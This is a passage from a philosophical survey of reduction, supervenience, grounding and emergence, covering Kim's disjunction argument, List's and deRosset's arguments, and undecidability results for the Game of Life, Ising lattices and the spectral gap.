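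Nagel's own account of reduction excluded miscellaneous disjunctions, because he required every definition to use a property that plays a role in the lower-level theory. Butterfield rejects this requirement if its purpose is to ensure that the lower-level theory explains the higher-level laws. He agrees with Sober that a law can still be explained even if its derivation contains many "or"s. If we can deduce from neuroscience that hungry mammals look for food, and also that hungry octopuses do, we seem to have explained why both do.

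A different reply to Kim is that properties can be distinct even if they necessarily apply to the same things. A figure with straight sides has three angles if and only if it has three sides. Yet being triangular seems to be about angles and being trilateral about sides. If these are two properties, then being well composed might also be distinct from D.

Leuenberger grants the reductionist the substantial assumption that necessarily coextensive properties are identical, because without it there would be no way to get from supervenience to reduction. Butterfield points out that G. E. Moore and R. M. Hare both thought moral properties supervene on natural ones, although Moore thought moral properties were real and wholly different from natural ones, and Hare was not a realist about them. But the triangle example alone doesn't support a nonreductive view, since having three angles and having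 three sides are both geometrical properties. A nonreductionist has to show that the higher-level property is distinct from D and that it isn't physical in some other way.

A standard for when properties are identical would help. Bader, in *Grounding, reduction, and analysis*, proposes that two nonfundamental properties are identical if and only if the same things ground them in the same ways. A property's grounds are what its instances obtain in virtue of. This standard is stricter than necessary coextension, but it doesn't by itself block Kim's conclusion. If physical properties ground being well composed in the same way that they ground a disjunction, and if joining physical properties with "and" and "or" yields a physical property, then being well composed is physical. If they ground it through special aesthetic norms, it is distinct from the disjunction D, even though whatever has one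 always has the other.

The condition about "and" and "or" is not trivial, because some families of properties are not closed under these operations. Bader notes, for example, that joining two nondisjunctive properties with "or" does not produce a nondisjunctive property. Kim thought that physicists should be free to define new properties from old ones without ceasing to do physics. Leuenberger mostly agrees, but he thinks mathematical operations are different. They let us define the property of being a set whose only member is an electron, which is hardly a physical property. It seems much more reasonable to call D physical, because D is defined from physical properties using only "not", "and" and "or".

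### Infinitely long definitions

One might deny that an infinitely long definition amounts to a reduction, because nobody could write it down or use it. Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, thinks it matters whether people can comprehend a definition, not whether it is finite. We don't know how to define "well composed" in terms of patches of colour, but the correct definition may still be finite. If it were a million pages long, scientists would have no more use for it than for an infinite one.

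List (2019), in *Levels*, gives an argument for irreducibility that does depend on infinity. In his framework, each level has its own set of possible worlds. A psychological world settles every psychological fact but leaves many physical facts open. One level supervenes on another if there is a function σ that maps each lower-level world to a higher-level world and has every higher-level world in its range. List represents multiple realizability by allowing σ to map several physical worlds to the same psychological world. Levels needn't form a linear order. Biological and geological facts presumably both supervene on physical facts, but neither supervenes on the other.

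Each level also has a language. A higher-level sentence S, such as "Ann is in pain", corresponds to a set of lower-level worlds, namely those that σ takes to worlds where S is true. In List's sense, S is reducible if some lower-level sentence is true in exactly those lower-level worlds. Supervenience guarantees that the set exists, but not that any sentence describes it. If there are infinitely many lower-level worlds, there are uncountably many sets of them, whereas a language like English has only countably many sentences, so almost all the sets have no sentence that describes them. List concludes that it would be a "cosmic coincidence" if all the sentences of the special sciences were reducible.

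List's argument shows that supervenience doesn't guarantee a finite translation, but not that reductions are unlikely. The special sciences also have only countably many sentences, and the sets of physical worlds they describe aren't chosen at random. In *Supervenience, Reduction, and Translation*, Dewar (2019) answers List by showing that certain mathematical constraints on supervenience ensure reducibility.

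An endless row of switches shows what such a constraint might be. Suppose the lower-level language has a name for each switch and the words "on", "not", "and" and "or", but not "some" or "all". "Some switch is on" has no translation into this language. Any sentence of the language mentions only finitely many switches, so it has the same truth value whether all the switches are off or the only one on is a switch it doesn't mention. But now suppose that, in every world, some finite collection of facts about particular switches settles whether a sentence S is true. By compactness, finitely many of these collections cover every world. We can translate S by taking the ones that make it true and joining them with "or".

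List's argument is also about sentences, so it doesn't show that there are irreducible *facts*. Suppose a fact is just the set of possible worlds where it obtains. Then the set of physical worlds in which Ann is in pain is a physical fact, even if no sentence of physics states it. List's conclusion would establish nonreductive determinationism only if facts were distinguished more finely than sets of possible worlds.

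### Counting switches

A finite digital system avoids these complications. Suppose that a panel has three switches, A, B and C, and let each letter mean that the switch is on. There are 2³ = 8 possible states, and most of the switches are on in 4 of them. So "Most switches are on" is equivalent to:

(A ∧ B ∧ C) ∨ (A ∧ B ∧ ¬C) ∨ (A ∧ ¬B ∧ C) ∨ (¬A ∧ B ∧ C)

This is Kim's disjunction for three switches. We can define any property that the states of the switches fix in the same way, by listing the states in which the panel has it. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to select from the eight states, and each selection has a definition.

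With 101 switches, there are 2¹⁰¹ states. Because 101 is odd, there are no ties, and flipping every switch turns a state with most switches on into one with most switches off. Most switches are therefore on in exactly half of the states. The definition needs a row for each of these, or 2¹⁰⁰ rows (about 1.3 × 10³⁰), which would take about 40 trillion years to write at a billion rows a second.

The length depends heavily on the vocabulary, as the table shows.

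| What we may use | Definition for 101 switches | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Not", "and", "or", with every state in full | All the states with most switches on | 2¹⁰⁰ rows |
| "And", "or", without irrelevant switches | These 51 are on, or those 51 are on, and so on | About 2 × 10²⁹ groups of 51 |
| The same, with new abbreviations | At least k of the first i switches are on, for each k up to 51 and i up to 101 | At most 5,151 short definitions |
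| Addition and numerals | s₁ + s₂ + ... + s₁₀₁ ≥ 51, where s is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off" | One line |
| "More ... than" | More switches are on than off | Six words |

Each abbreviation's definition can use earlier abbreviations because at least k of the first i switches are on if and only if either at least k of the first i − 1 are on, or at least k − 1 of the first i − 1 are on and switch i is also on.

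We could also define having most switches on in one word, by introducing a word for it. So whether a property has a short definition depends on which vocabulary is allowed. But once we choose a vocabulary, most properties have no short definition. With 128 symbols, there are only about 2⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ expressions of up to a million symbols, whereas the number of properties that 101 switches can determine is 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰¹. Almost all of these properties, unlike having most switches on, therefore have no definition of a million symbols or fewer.

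### Which disagreements remain

If reduction requires only a correct definition of any length, determination implies reduction in every finite digital system. Any property fixed by the states of the 101 switches can therefore be defined in terms of those states. Strong supervenience in general also implies reduction if we allow infinitely long definitions. Someone who accepts these standards and still says that a property is irreducible has to deny that the base fixes it. For example, the states of the switches don't fix whether they control a railway or a theatre's lights.

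The disagreement is real if reduction requires a usable definition or explanation. Suppose a lamp lights whenever most of its 101 switches are on. Someone with a table of the lamp's state for every combination of switches could predict what it will do, but she might never notice that it doesn't matter which switches are on, and she couldn't use the table alone to predict how a similar lamp with 103 switches would behave. Butterfield makes a similar point about fitness in biology. What makes a cockroach fit is very different from what makes a daffodil fit, and a separate theory of each wouldn't give us the general truths that the theory of natural selection does. These are good reasons to keep higher-level concepts, though their strength varies between sciences. But a reductionist can accept them, since a fact may be physical even if it is useless to state it in physical terms.

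The disagreement about whether the facts are distinct is harder to settle. Suppose that A and B are on and C is off. This fixes the fact that most of the switches are on, but it isn't the same fact, because most of them would still have been on if C had been on and A off. A reductionist will instead identify the fact that most are on with the less specific fact that the panel is in one of the four states listed above. A nonreductionist can deny that this disjunctive fact is a lower-level fact, but this seems implausible for switches. Otherwise, she has to say that two facts can obtain in exactly the same possible situations and still be distinct. This view is coherent, but to support it she needs a difference between the facts beyond the wording of the sentences that state them, such as a difference in what explains them or in what they explain.

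## What explains the link between the levels

If the lower-level facts fix the higher-level facts, we can ask why. Reductionists can simply appeal to identity. If pain is brain state N, then being in N is being in pain, so nobody can be in N without being in pain. Nonreductionists think pain and N are distinct, so they need a different answer.

Terence Horgan pressed the demand for an explanation in 1993, using the word "superdupervenience" for supervenience that can be explained in a way a materialist can accept. A physicalist who treats the supervenience of the mental as a brute fact is in no obviously better position than Moore was with goodness, because the connection between the levels is then one more basic feature of the world not included in physics.

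Functional realization explains the link between levels in some cases. Once we know what a pill's chemicals do to people, and what "soporific" means, we can see why the pill is soporific. Philosophers disagree about whether every acceptable explanation has to work like this.

### Must the link be knowable a priori?

David Chalmers and Frank Jackson think that such explanations do have to work like this. They describe someone who knows every physical truth, every truth about what experiences people have, where she herself is, and that there is nothing else in the world. They claim that she could work out all other ordinary truths a priori, that is, by reasoning alone. For example, she knows that the clear liquid that fills the lakes and that people drink is H₂O. Anyone who understands the word "water" could tell from information like this that the lakes contain water. She doesn't need a definition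 of "water", just as people can usually tell whether someone knows something without a definition of "knowledge". Chalmers and Jackson include the truths about experience because philosophers disagree about whether the physical truths alone imply them. Chalmers thinks they don't, and concludes that consciousness isn't physical.

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker deny that understanding the word "water" is enough to deduce from the microphysical facts that water is H₂O. The concept leaves open whether the lakes also contain some ghostly stuff that does part of what we think water does. They think we identify water with H₂O because this is the simplest explanation of what we observe. Smart argued in the same way for identifying sensations with brain processes. On their view, pain could be the neural state N even if nobody could ever deduce this from neuroscience.

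Chalmers and Jackson can reply that the clause "there is nothing else" already excludes ghostly stuff. They can also say that any principle of simplicity needed to reach the conclusion may itself be a priori. So the dispute depends largely on whether our standards for choosing between theories come from experience.

Whether we can deduce higher-level facts from lower-level ones does not decide between reductionism and nonreductionism. An identity can hold even if nobody can deduce it. Conversely, we can deduce "Most of the switches are on" from "A and B are on, and C is off", although these sentences state different facts.

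### Grounding

Many nonreductionists answer Horgan's demand by appealing to grounding, the noncausal relation we express with "in virtue of". In *Metaphysical Dependence*, Rosen takes grounding to be a notion we understand but can't define in simpler terms. A glass, for example, is fragile in virtue of how its molecules are arranged, and if keeping a tiger as a pet in Princeton is illegal, some nonlegal facts make it illegal.

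The legal example also shows why supervenience can't explain the link between the levels. Legal positivists think that social facts alone ground the law, whereas their opponents think that moral facts also help ground it. The opponents may still think that the moral facts supervene on the social facts, so both sides can agree that worlds with the same social facts have the same laws while disagreeing about what grounds those laws.

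We can write "Γ < φ" for "the facts in Γ together ground φ". Rosen assumes that grounding is transitive, that no fact even partly grounds itself, and that if one fact helps to ground another, the second doesn't help to ground the first. So grounding is one-way, unlike determination as Post understands it. Every fact in Γ has to help ground φ, so adding an irrelevant fact to Γ can make "Γ < φ" false.

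Grounding allows for multiple realizability. *Grounding Explanations* (deRosset 2013) gives the example of Al, who is 5 feet 4 inches tall, and Beth, who is 5 feet 8, so their average height is 5 feet 6. They have this average in virtue of their heights, although other heights would have given the same average. Nonreductionists can likewise say that physical facts ground the facts about metabolism, even though metabolism could have occurred under an alien physics.

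Reductionists can use grounding too. Rosen proposes that when one fact reduces to another, it is grounded in that other fact. If to be a square is to be an equilateral rectangle, a figure is a square in virtue of being an equilateral rectangle. But if the reduced fact is identical to the fact it reduces to, it would have to ground itself, which is impossible if grounding is asymmetric.

One solution is to distinguish facts more finely. Rosen thinks of facts as built from objects, properties and connectives, roughly as sentences are built from words. The two facts about the figure can then differ, since one contains the property of being a square and the other a combination of properties. But a reductionist who accepts this view would have to say that the lower-level fact specifies what it is for the higher-level fact to obtain, rather than that the two facts are identical.

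deRosset keeps the identity. On his account of reductionism, a biological fact is identical to one physical fact, and *further* physical facts ground it. With the three switches, the fact that most are on is identical to the fact that the panel is in one of four states. The fact that A and B are on and C is off then grounds this less specific fact. Nothing grounds itself, and both facts are about switches.

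### The determination constraint

DeRosset has nonreductionist sympathies, but he argues that nonreductionists can't use grounding in this way. His argument relies on testing claims about what grounds what by looking for counterexamples, as people already do. For example, it is false that a certain oxygen nucleus, n, is stable in virtue of being an oxygen nucleus, because some oxygen nuclei are radioactive. It is also false that n has a mass of about 16 atomic mass units in virtue of containing exactly eight protons, because nuclei with eight protons can have different numbers of neutrons. This second claim passes the test if we add that n contains exactly eight neutrons.

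deRosset calls the radioactive nuclei "confounding cases". They are like n as far as the proposed grounds go, but they differ from n in what those grounds are supposed to explain. His determination constraint is that a true claim about full grounds has no confounding cases. Physicalists rely on the same idea when they deny that zombies are possible, since a zombie twin of Joe would be a confounding case for the claim that Joe is conscious in virtue of his physical properties.

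To apply the constraint, we join the proposed grounds with "and", write "if" before them and "then" before what they ground, replace each name with a variable, and put "for all" at the front. The claim about n's mass becomes:

∀x(x is a nucleus with exactly eight protons and eight neutrons → x has a mass of about 16 units)

We have to use one name for each thing. Otherwise, "Clemens is an American author in virtue of the fact that Twain is American and Twain is an author" would fail the test, because the two names would become two variables. We leave predicates such as "is a nucleus" as they are.

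### The argument about metabolism

Let M be the fact that metabolism occurs in the cells of living organisms. According to what deRosset calls standard nonreductivism:

- **Fact Uniqueness:** the only analysis of M is that metabolism has the property of occurring in the cells of living organisms.
- **Entity Autonomy:** metabolism is distinct from every physical process.
- **Entity Determination:** M is grounded in physical facts that don't involve metabolism or any other distinctively biological entity.

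These claims conflict with the determination constraint as follows.

1. By Entity Determination, some physical facts ground M without involving metabolism. Let Φ(p, q, ...) state these facts, where p, q and so on are the physical things they involve.
2. By Entity Autonomy, metabolism isn't p, q or any of the others. By Fact Uniqueness, we can't state M properly without naming metabolism. So the name "metabolism" occurs in the statement of M but not in the statement of its grounds.
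3. When we replace names with variables, "metabolism" therefore gets a variable of its own, y. By the determination constraint, ∀x₁∀x₂...∀y(Φ(x₁, x₂, ...) → y occurs in the cells of living organisms).
4. The physical facts obtain, so Φ(p, q, ...) is true.
5. It follows that everything occurs in the cells of living organisms. But world wars and thermonuclear explosions don't.

The claim about mass has n on both sides, so it connects each nucleus's mass with its own protons and neutrons. But nothing connects the physical facts in Φ with metabolism rather than with explosions.

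A reductionist can avoid the problem by identifying M with the physical fact that some process plays a certain physical role (F) and occurs in certain places (G), written ∃x(Fx ∧ Gx). If p is such a process, the fact that Fp ∧ Gp grounds M. The corresponding generalisation, ∀y((Fy ∧ Gy) → ∃x(Fx ∧ Gx)), is a truth of logic. A dualist about biology avoids the problem by denying that physical facts ground M, and an eliminativist avoids it by denying that M is a fact.

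### Rejecting a premise

Someone who rejects Fact Uniqueness might say that M is also the fact that every metabolic event occurs in the cells of living organisms. This sentence names no particular thing, so it avoids the problem of a stray variable. But deRosset thinks the problem returns for facts about particular things. Suppose a certain gene, t, makes a corn plant sterile, and we identify t with a stretch of DNA. If an alien substance slowly replaced the DNA and did the same job, the gene would seem to survive although the DNA would not, so the two seem to be distinct.

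I find the argument about the gene less convincing than the original argument about metabolism, which required only that creatures made of other stuff could have metabolism. The gene argument requires one particular gene to survive the loss of all its matter, and we could say instead that the plant has acquired a new gene that does what the old one did. deRosset thinks that anyone who resists the gene argument will find it hard to accept the metabolism argument, but it isn't obvious that rejecting the former requires rejecting the latter.

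Anyone who rejects Entity Autonomy must say either that metabolism is a physical process or that there are metabolic events but no such thing as metabolism. The first option conflicts with multiple realizability, which was the main reason for nonreductionism about M. The second allows the word "metabolic" to express biological facts without standing for a biological property. deRosset calls this "predicate dualism", and it faces the same problem about the gene.

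If we reject Entity Determination, then however far down we go, some of the facts that ground M involve metabolism. deRosset calls this "dual-aspect vitalism" and finds it hardly more plausible than dualism. Tatjana von Solodkoff proposes a milder version, in which the full explanation of M includes principles linking physical processes with metabolism, but these principles are not a metaphysical part of it. deRosset replies that these principles still mention metabolism, and that nonreductionists wanted a level of nature without metabolism.

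### Rejecting the constraint

A thermonuclear explosion may not seem like a counterexample, because the physical facts in Φ have nothing to do with it. deRosset agrees that such cases don't look very worrying, but he can't find a good way to exclude them. We might count something as a confounding case only if the things in the proposed grounds are parts of it. But suppose someone says that nucleus n is stable because a different nucleus, n*, is an oxygen nucleus. An unstable nucleus u shows that this silly explanation is false, but the new rule would wrongly exclude u because n* is not part of it. We also can't require the grounds of a fact about a thing to concern that thing's parts, since the fact that it is sunny can ground the fact that either it is sunny or n is stable.

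We could instead require only that the grounds necessitate the grounded fact. An explosion would then not refute the claim that Φ grounds M, because only a world with the physical facts in Φ but without M could do that. This requirement may be too weak. If n could not have had a different number of neutrons, it may be impossible for n to be an oxygen nucleus without being stable, but being oxygen doesn't explain its stability. Even so, if deRosset's argument succeeds, it shows only that nonreductionists can't explain M by grounding it in facts that leave out metabolism. M may still supervene on the physical facts.

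Some philosophers deny that grounds have to necessitate what they ground. Alexander Skiles argues that the whiteness of each Swiss swan grounds the fact that every swan in Switzerland is white, although those swans could all have been white even if someone had imported a black one. deRosset replies that the swans' colours are only part of the grounds, which also include the fact that these are all the swans in Switzerland. Chalmers and Jackson need a similar clause, "there is nothing else".

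Jonathan Dancy offers a different proposal, which distinguishes grounds from enabling conditions. Striking a match causes it to burn only if there isn't a 150-mph wind, but we don't usually call the absence of such a wind a cause. Similarly, a fact connecting the physical processes with metabolism might enable them to ground M without being one of the grounds. Miller (2022), in *Essentialist Non-Reductivism*, explains why the same problem then arises for the enabling fact. That fact involves metabolism, so we can ask what grounds it. If nothing does, a fact about metabolism is fundamental. If something does, the constraint requires a further enabling fact about metabolism, and so on.

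### The appeal to essences

Miller thinks nonreductionists can stop this regress with facts about essence, or what it is to be a certain thing. For example, one might claim that the set {Socrates} contains a philosopher in virtue of the fact that Socrates is a philosopher. If we treat "{Socrates}" as a simple name, the constraint yields the absurd generalisation that if anyone is a philosopher, everything contains a philosopher. The generalisation omits the fact that {Socrates} is, by its nature, the set whose only member is Socrates. Miller therefore weakens the constraint so that we add such truths about essence to the "if" part of the generalisation without counting them as grounds.

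He extends this to something multiply realizable, the species Dog. The existence of a particular dog, Fido, grounds the existence of the species, which could have existed without Fido. Fido's existence is connected to the species' existence because the species is by nature something that arises from any dogs there are. The corresponding generalisation is roughly that if y is a dog, and it is part of z's nature to arise from whatever dogs exist, then z exists. The variable for the species, z, now appears in both the condition and the conclusion, so the conclusion introduces no new variable. Miller thinks metabolism can be treated in the same way.

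This helps only if the facts about essence don't need grounds that raise the problem again. If we ask why water contains hydrogen, "That is just what water is" seems a good place to stop. To explain this, Miller pictures grounding as a machine that takes in some facts and produces others. The machine never produces fundamental facts, so they can only be inputs. But it produces some facts without any input, and Miller suggests that these include facts about essence, which would then need no further explanation even though they aren't fundamental.

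This is a good reply to deRosset's argument if the essences are plausible, but a nonreductionist has to persuade us that they are. Otherwise, a dualist could say that it is part of the nature of pain to occur whenever someone is in N, and that this needs no explanation. Horgan's demand would then be too easy to meet. We understand sets well enough to see why {Socrates} has its nature. The obvious candidate for the nature of metabolism is a causal role, such as breaking down food to release energy. But if we can specify that role in physical terms, a reductionist can identify M with the fact that something plays it.

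### More truths without more facts

deRosset (2017), in *Grounding the Unreal*, describes a view on which "Something is alive" is true but states no fact. All facts are physical, and they make the biological truths true. This isn't eliminativism, because biology remains true. It isn't fact reduction either, because "Something is alive" doesn't state a physical fact.

If neither biology nor chemistry has any facts of its own, it is hard to explain how biology can depend on chemistry. deRosset uses collections of physical facts as substitutes for the missing facts. Suppose that the physical fact g is enough on its own to make "Something is alive" true, and that two other physical facts, h₁ and h₂, are enough together. The substitute for the missing biological fact is then the collection {{g}, {h₁, h₂}}. In the simplest case, a chemical truth explains a biological truth if the chemical truth's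 collection is one of the things that make the biological truth true. Without g, the collection would not exist, but something might still be alive, so the collection is not itself a biological fact.

deRosset shows that for any such view there is a corresponding view on which every truth states a fact, and that the two agree completely about what grounds what. So a list of true grounding claims doesn't by itself tell us whether there are any biological facts.

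However, the view implies that two truths that state no facts and have the same immediate grounds must ground the same things, since they have the same substitute. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that "or" sentences state no facts of their own.

1. Suppose that P is true, Q is false, and "P or Q" grounds some truth R that could have been false.
2. "P or not R" is true only because P is, so it has the same immediate grounds as "P or Q". It must therefore ground R as well.
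3. If grounds necessitate what they ground, R is true in every possible situation in which "P or not R" is true.
4. But "P or not R" is true in any situation in which R is false. So there is no such situation, which contradicts step 1.

deRosset's preferred solution is to say that P's truthmakers make "P or Q" true only *given* whatever makes Q false. The two "or" sentences then have different grounds, but he admits that this seems somewhat ad hoc.

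DeRosset also doesn't think that this view escapes his argument about metabolism. The view is designed to copy everything a believer in biological facts says about grounding. So if the constraint requires the grounds of facts about gene t to involve t, the copy must also include truths about t at every level.

### What grounds the grounding facts?

Theodore Sider raised a more general problem for grounding, which deRosset calls "the collapse". Suppose that facts about where people live, what they do and what they think ground the fact that Beijing is a city. It is then a further fact that the first facts ground the second. If nothing grounds this further fact, it is fundamental. But it is partly about Beijing, so a complete description of the fundamental level would have to mention Beijing. The same reasoning applies to genes and to someone's preference for oatmeal, so every entity would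 end up at the fundamental level.

deRosset answers that the grounding fact has grounds of its own, which are the very facts about people that ground Beijing's being a city. If Γ < φ, then Γ also grounds the fact that Γ < φ. This starts an endless series, but each new grounding fact has the same grounds as the last, so none of them is fundamental.

deRosset's answer to Sider is hard to combine with the determination constraint. The fact that Γ grounds Beijing's being a city involves Beijing. If Γ doesn't mention Beijing, replacing the names with variables again produces a stray variable, and the resulting generalisation would imply that the facts about people make the Eiffel Tower a city. So nonreductionists who accept the constraint need something like Miller's essences before they can use deRosset's answer.

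Solving these problems would still leave the question of what grounding achieves. Physicalists often say that higher-level facts are "nothing over and above" physical facts. If this means that they are identical to physical facts, nonreductionists can't say it. If it means only that physical facts ground them, a complete list of facts will still include M as well as the physical facts. A nonreductionist can reply that once the physical facts are in place, nothing more has to happen for M to obtain. But a dualist who thinks that the laws linking brains to experiences could not have been different can say the same about pain. The two positions differ in whether the connection has the kind of explanation Horgan asked for, one that doesn't simply assume the connection.

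## What emergence in complex systems shows about determination

People often call a property of a whole "emergent" if the parts lack it and nobody would have expected it from them. Some infer that the parts don't determine the property. If they are right, determinationism is false of many complex systems, and there is no link between the levels for identity or grounding to explain.

Calling a property "emergent" can express at least three claims. The property may be surprising, as a glider's steady progress is to someone who knows only the rule for cells. It may be underivable, either because the derivation is too long for anyone to carry out or because no algorithm could carry it out. Or the base may not fix it, so that two systems could have the same base but differ in the property. Only the third claim contradicts determinationism. The 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, for example, is fixed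 even if nobody ever works it out.

### Broad and strong emergence

In 1925, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad argued that the parts sometimes fail to determine the whole. He thought that someone who knew everything about hydrogen and oxygen, separately and in their other compounds, couldn't deduce the properties of water. We would also need a law stating that hydrogen and oxygen atoms arranged as they are in water have these properties, and we could discover it only by studying water. Broad called such laws "trans-ordinal" because they link one order of complexity to the next. They are basic laws, which don't follow from the laws about atoms.

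Given the trans-ordinal laws, which link the levels, the arrangement of the atoms fixes the properties of the water, just as brain states fix experiences for a dualist who believes in strict linking laws. Philosophers now call Broad's view strong emergence, meaning that the base fixes the higher-level property only together with such extra laws.

Strong emergence could affect how particles move. Butterfield discusses Brian McLaughlin's account of Broad, in which atoms exert "configurational forces" only when enough of them are close together. Suppose atom A is near atoms B and C. If all forces act between pairs, the force on A is F_AB + F_AC, and we can measure each part by studying two atoms at a time. A configurational force would add a third term, F_ABC, which we could not detect by experimenting on pairs.

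This was a reasonable conjecture in 1925. But two years later, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain the bond in a hydrogen molecule using only the electrical forces between pairs of particles. Biologists likewise stopped appealing to vital forces, though Butterfield says it was perfectly sensible to believe in them before the rise of biochemistry and molecular biology.

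Some philosophers of chemistry think this history is less damaging to Broad. Eric Scerri disputes McLaughlin's claim that quantum chemistry refuted Broad, and Robin Hendry argues that physics doesn't account for the shapes of molecules. One reason for doubt is that the same basic equation covers ethanol and dimethyl ether, which contain the same nuclei and electrons but have different shapes. Chemists also usually put in rough positions for the nuclei before they calculate anything else. This is a good objection to the claim that chemists deduce molecular shape from the equation alone. But it doesn't show that two molecules in the same quantum state could have different shapes, which would have to be true if the quantum state didn't fix the shape.

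Physicists have taken configurational forces seriously since then. In the 1970s, Anthony Leggett suspected that explaining superfluid helium would require something like them, but ordinary quantum mechanics turned out to be enough. Strong emergence is thus an empirical hypothesis, and evidence against it in chemistry doesn't refute it everywhere. David Chalmers, for instance, thinks consciousness is strongly emergent.

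If Leggett's suspicion had been right, physicists would presumably have added the new forces to their theory. As Butterfield points out, superfluidity might then have supervened on the enlarged physics, but not on a physics of two-body forces.

### Anderson's "More Is Different"

The physicist Philip Anderson's "More Is Different" (1972) is probably the most famous defence of emergence by a scientist, but it doesn't support Broad. Abbott, in *Emergence Explained*, quotes Anderson as fully accepting reductionism, by which he meant that the same fundamental laws control all the matter we know about in detail. He rejected the "constructionist hypothesis", that reducing everything to simple laws gives us the "ability to start from those laws and reconstruct the universe". He thought that each level of complexity requires new concepts and generalisations, so psychology is not applied biology,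 nor is biology applied chemistry.

One of his examples was symmetry. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top, and it turns inside out tens of billions of times a second. In its lowest-energy state, it favours neither orientation, as we might expect from laws that favour neither. But a sugar molecule is much bigger and stays left-handed or right-handed for as long as anyone is likely to observe it. Someone who knew only the laws and the list of atoms couldn't tell whether a given sugar molecule was left-handed or right-handed.

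The laws alone therefore don't fix the molecule's handedness. But determinationists don't usually claim that they do, because the base normally includes the positions of the atoms, which do fix it. Anderson's opponent Steven Weinberg similarly allowed for initial conditions and historical accidents. He held that the laws of weather are in principle mathematical consequences of the laws of air, water and radiation, although he didn't think those underlying laws were more useful for forecasting. Anderson complained that "in principle" leaves out most of the work scientists have to do. Both could be right, since facts about particles can fix a storm even if nobody would have thought of storms by studying particles.

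### Weak emergence in the Game of Life

In 1997, the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a definition of emergence that assumes determination. A property is weakly emergent if the base fixes it but we can derive it only by simulating the system step by step, or by something equally laborious. The glider's position after four million ticks isn't weakly emergent, because we know it moves one cell down and one cell across every four ticks. The fate of another five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino, seems to be:

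```
. # #
# # .
. # .
```

The R-pentomino, a five-cell pattern in Conway's Game of Life, grows and sheds debris for 1,103 ticks before it stabilizes with 116 live cells, including 30 in six departing gliders. The rule and the five starting cells determine this outcome, but people discovered it by running the pattern. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for predicting the result, so calling it weakly emergent is partly a guess that mathematicians won't find one.

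More is known about Life patterns in general. Streams of gliders can carry signals, and with enough of them one can build a pattern that simulates any computer program. Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, say that direct simulation is the only viable general method of predicting such a system. The reason is Alan Turing's theorem of 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt:

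1. Suppose that a program H could do this.
2. Write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. If the answer is yes, D runs for ever. If the answer is no, D halts.
3. Give D its own text. Then D halts if and only if H's answer is that D doesn't halt, so H is wrong about D.

For any program, we can build a Life pattern that produces a certain signal if and only if the program halts. An algorithm that could tell, for every starting pattern, whether the signal will ever appear would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. We can still find out what any pattern will look like at tick 1,000 by running it. But if the signal never appears, we may run the simulation forever without learning that it never will.

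The starting cells and the rule still fix the pattern's future, including whether the signal ever appears, because each tick fixes the next. The proof depends on this, since a pattern couldn't reliably simulate a program if its cells didn't fix its future.

The result also requires an unlimited grid. A grid of 10 by 10 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so within that many ticks it must repeat a state and then cycle forever. Simulating it through one full cycle would be enough to answer every question about its future, although no actual computer could finish the simulation.

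### Magnets whose magnetisation no algorithm can calculate

Gu and colleagues wanted to strengthen Anderson's case with a proof about a standard model of magnets. In a square Ising lattice, each point of a grid has a spin, s, with the value 0 or 1. The energy depends on each spin and on its interactions with its neighbours:

H = Σ c_xy s_x s_y + Σ M_x s_x

Here c_xy is the strength of the interaction between the spins at x and y, and M_x is an external magnetic field at x. The ground states are the arrangements with the lowest energy.

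A ground state can carry out a calculation. For example, the energy s₁ + s₂ − 2s₁s₂ is 0 if two spins are equal and 1 if they differ. If a magnetic field holds the first spin at 1, the second will also be 1 in the ground state, so the pair acts as a wire that copies a bit. Larger blocks of spins can represent any logical operation in the same way. Gu and colleagues join such blocks so that successive layers of the lattice represent successive time steps of a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life. The magnetic field sets the first layer, and the remaining layers of the ground state represent the later steps. Some of these one-dimensional systems can simulate any computer.

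They then insert large "magnifier" blocks, in which nearly all the spins match the value the block receives, either 1 or 0. The magnetisation of the whole lattice (the proportion of spins that are 1) now depends almost entirely on the proportion of cells that are on in the simulated system. Since that proportion can depend on what the simulated computer does, no algorithm can calculate the magnetisation of every such lattice. If one could, it would also solve problems that no algorithm can solve. The same holds for several other large-scale properties, such as how strongly distant spins are correlated.

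There are also particular lattices whose magnetisation we can't prove from a given set of axioms. If the axioms always yielded a correct proof of the value, a computer could find the value by checking possible proofs one by one until it reached the right one, but no algorithm can find the value in every case.

Gu and colleagues proved a limit on what algorithms and proofs can establish about such properties. They conclude that no law about the properties can be deduced from the fundamental interactions, and that physicists may have to discover the properties by experiment. However, they didn't find two lattices that have the same interactions and field but different magnetisations. Their construction works only because the interactions and the field fix the magnetisation, since otherwise no one could learn anything about the computer from it.

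They consider the objection that real magnets are finite, so one could in principle calculate the energy of every arrangement and pick out the lowest. They reply that physicists can't understand real materials without concepts, such as phase transitions, that strictly apply only to infinite systems. This is a good reason to study infinite lattices, but it doesn't show that any real magnet has a magnetisation that no algorithm can calculate. An experiment on a finite sample also couldn't establish the magnetisation of an infinite lattice.

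### The spectral gap

The spectral gap of a quantum system is the difference between its two lowest energies. It affects how a material behaves at low temperatures. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) considered square lattices of L by L particles, in which each particle interacts only with its neighbours and the interactions are the same everywhere. They call such a system gapped if it has a single lowest-energy state and its gap is at least some fixed γ > 0 for all sufficiently large L. They call it gapless if, as L grows without limit, the energies just above the lowest merge into a continuous range.

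They showed how to write down, for each whole number n, a set of interactions H(n) that makes the system gapped if a certain universal computer halts on input n and gapless if it doesn't. In outline:

1. The interactions give the system a lowest-energy state that records a whole computation. If |ψₜ⟩ is the state of the computer at step t, the record of T steps is the quantum superposition (1/√T) Σ |t⟩|ψₜ⟩.
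2. A further term adds energy if the computer halts. The energy from one record shrinks as the record gets longer, so a single record would make no difference to an infinite lattice.
3. The particles also act as tiles whose edges must match. The tiles form squares whose sizes are the powers of 4, and a copy of the computation runs along an edge of every square. If the computer halts, the number of squares big enough to show it grows with the area of the lattice, and so does the total energy. If it doesn't halt, an adjustment keeps the lowest energy just below zero.
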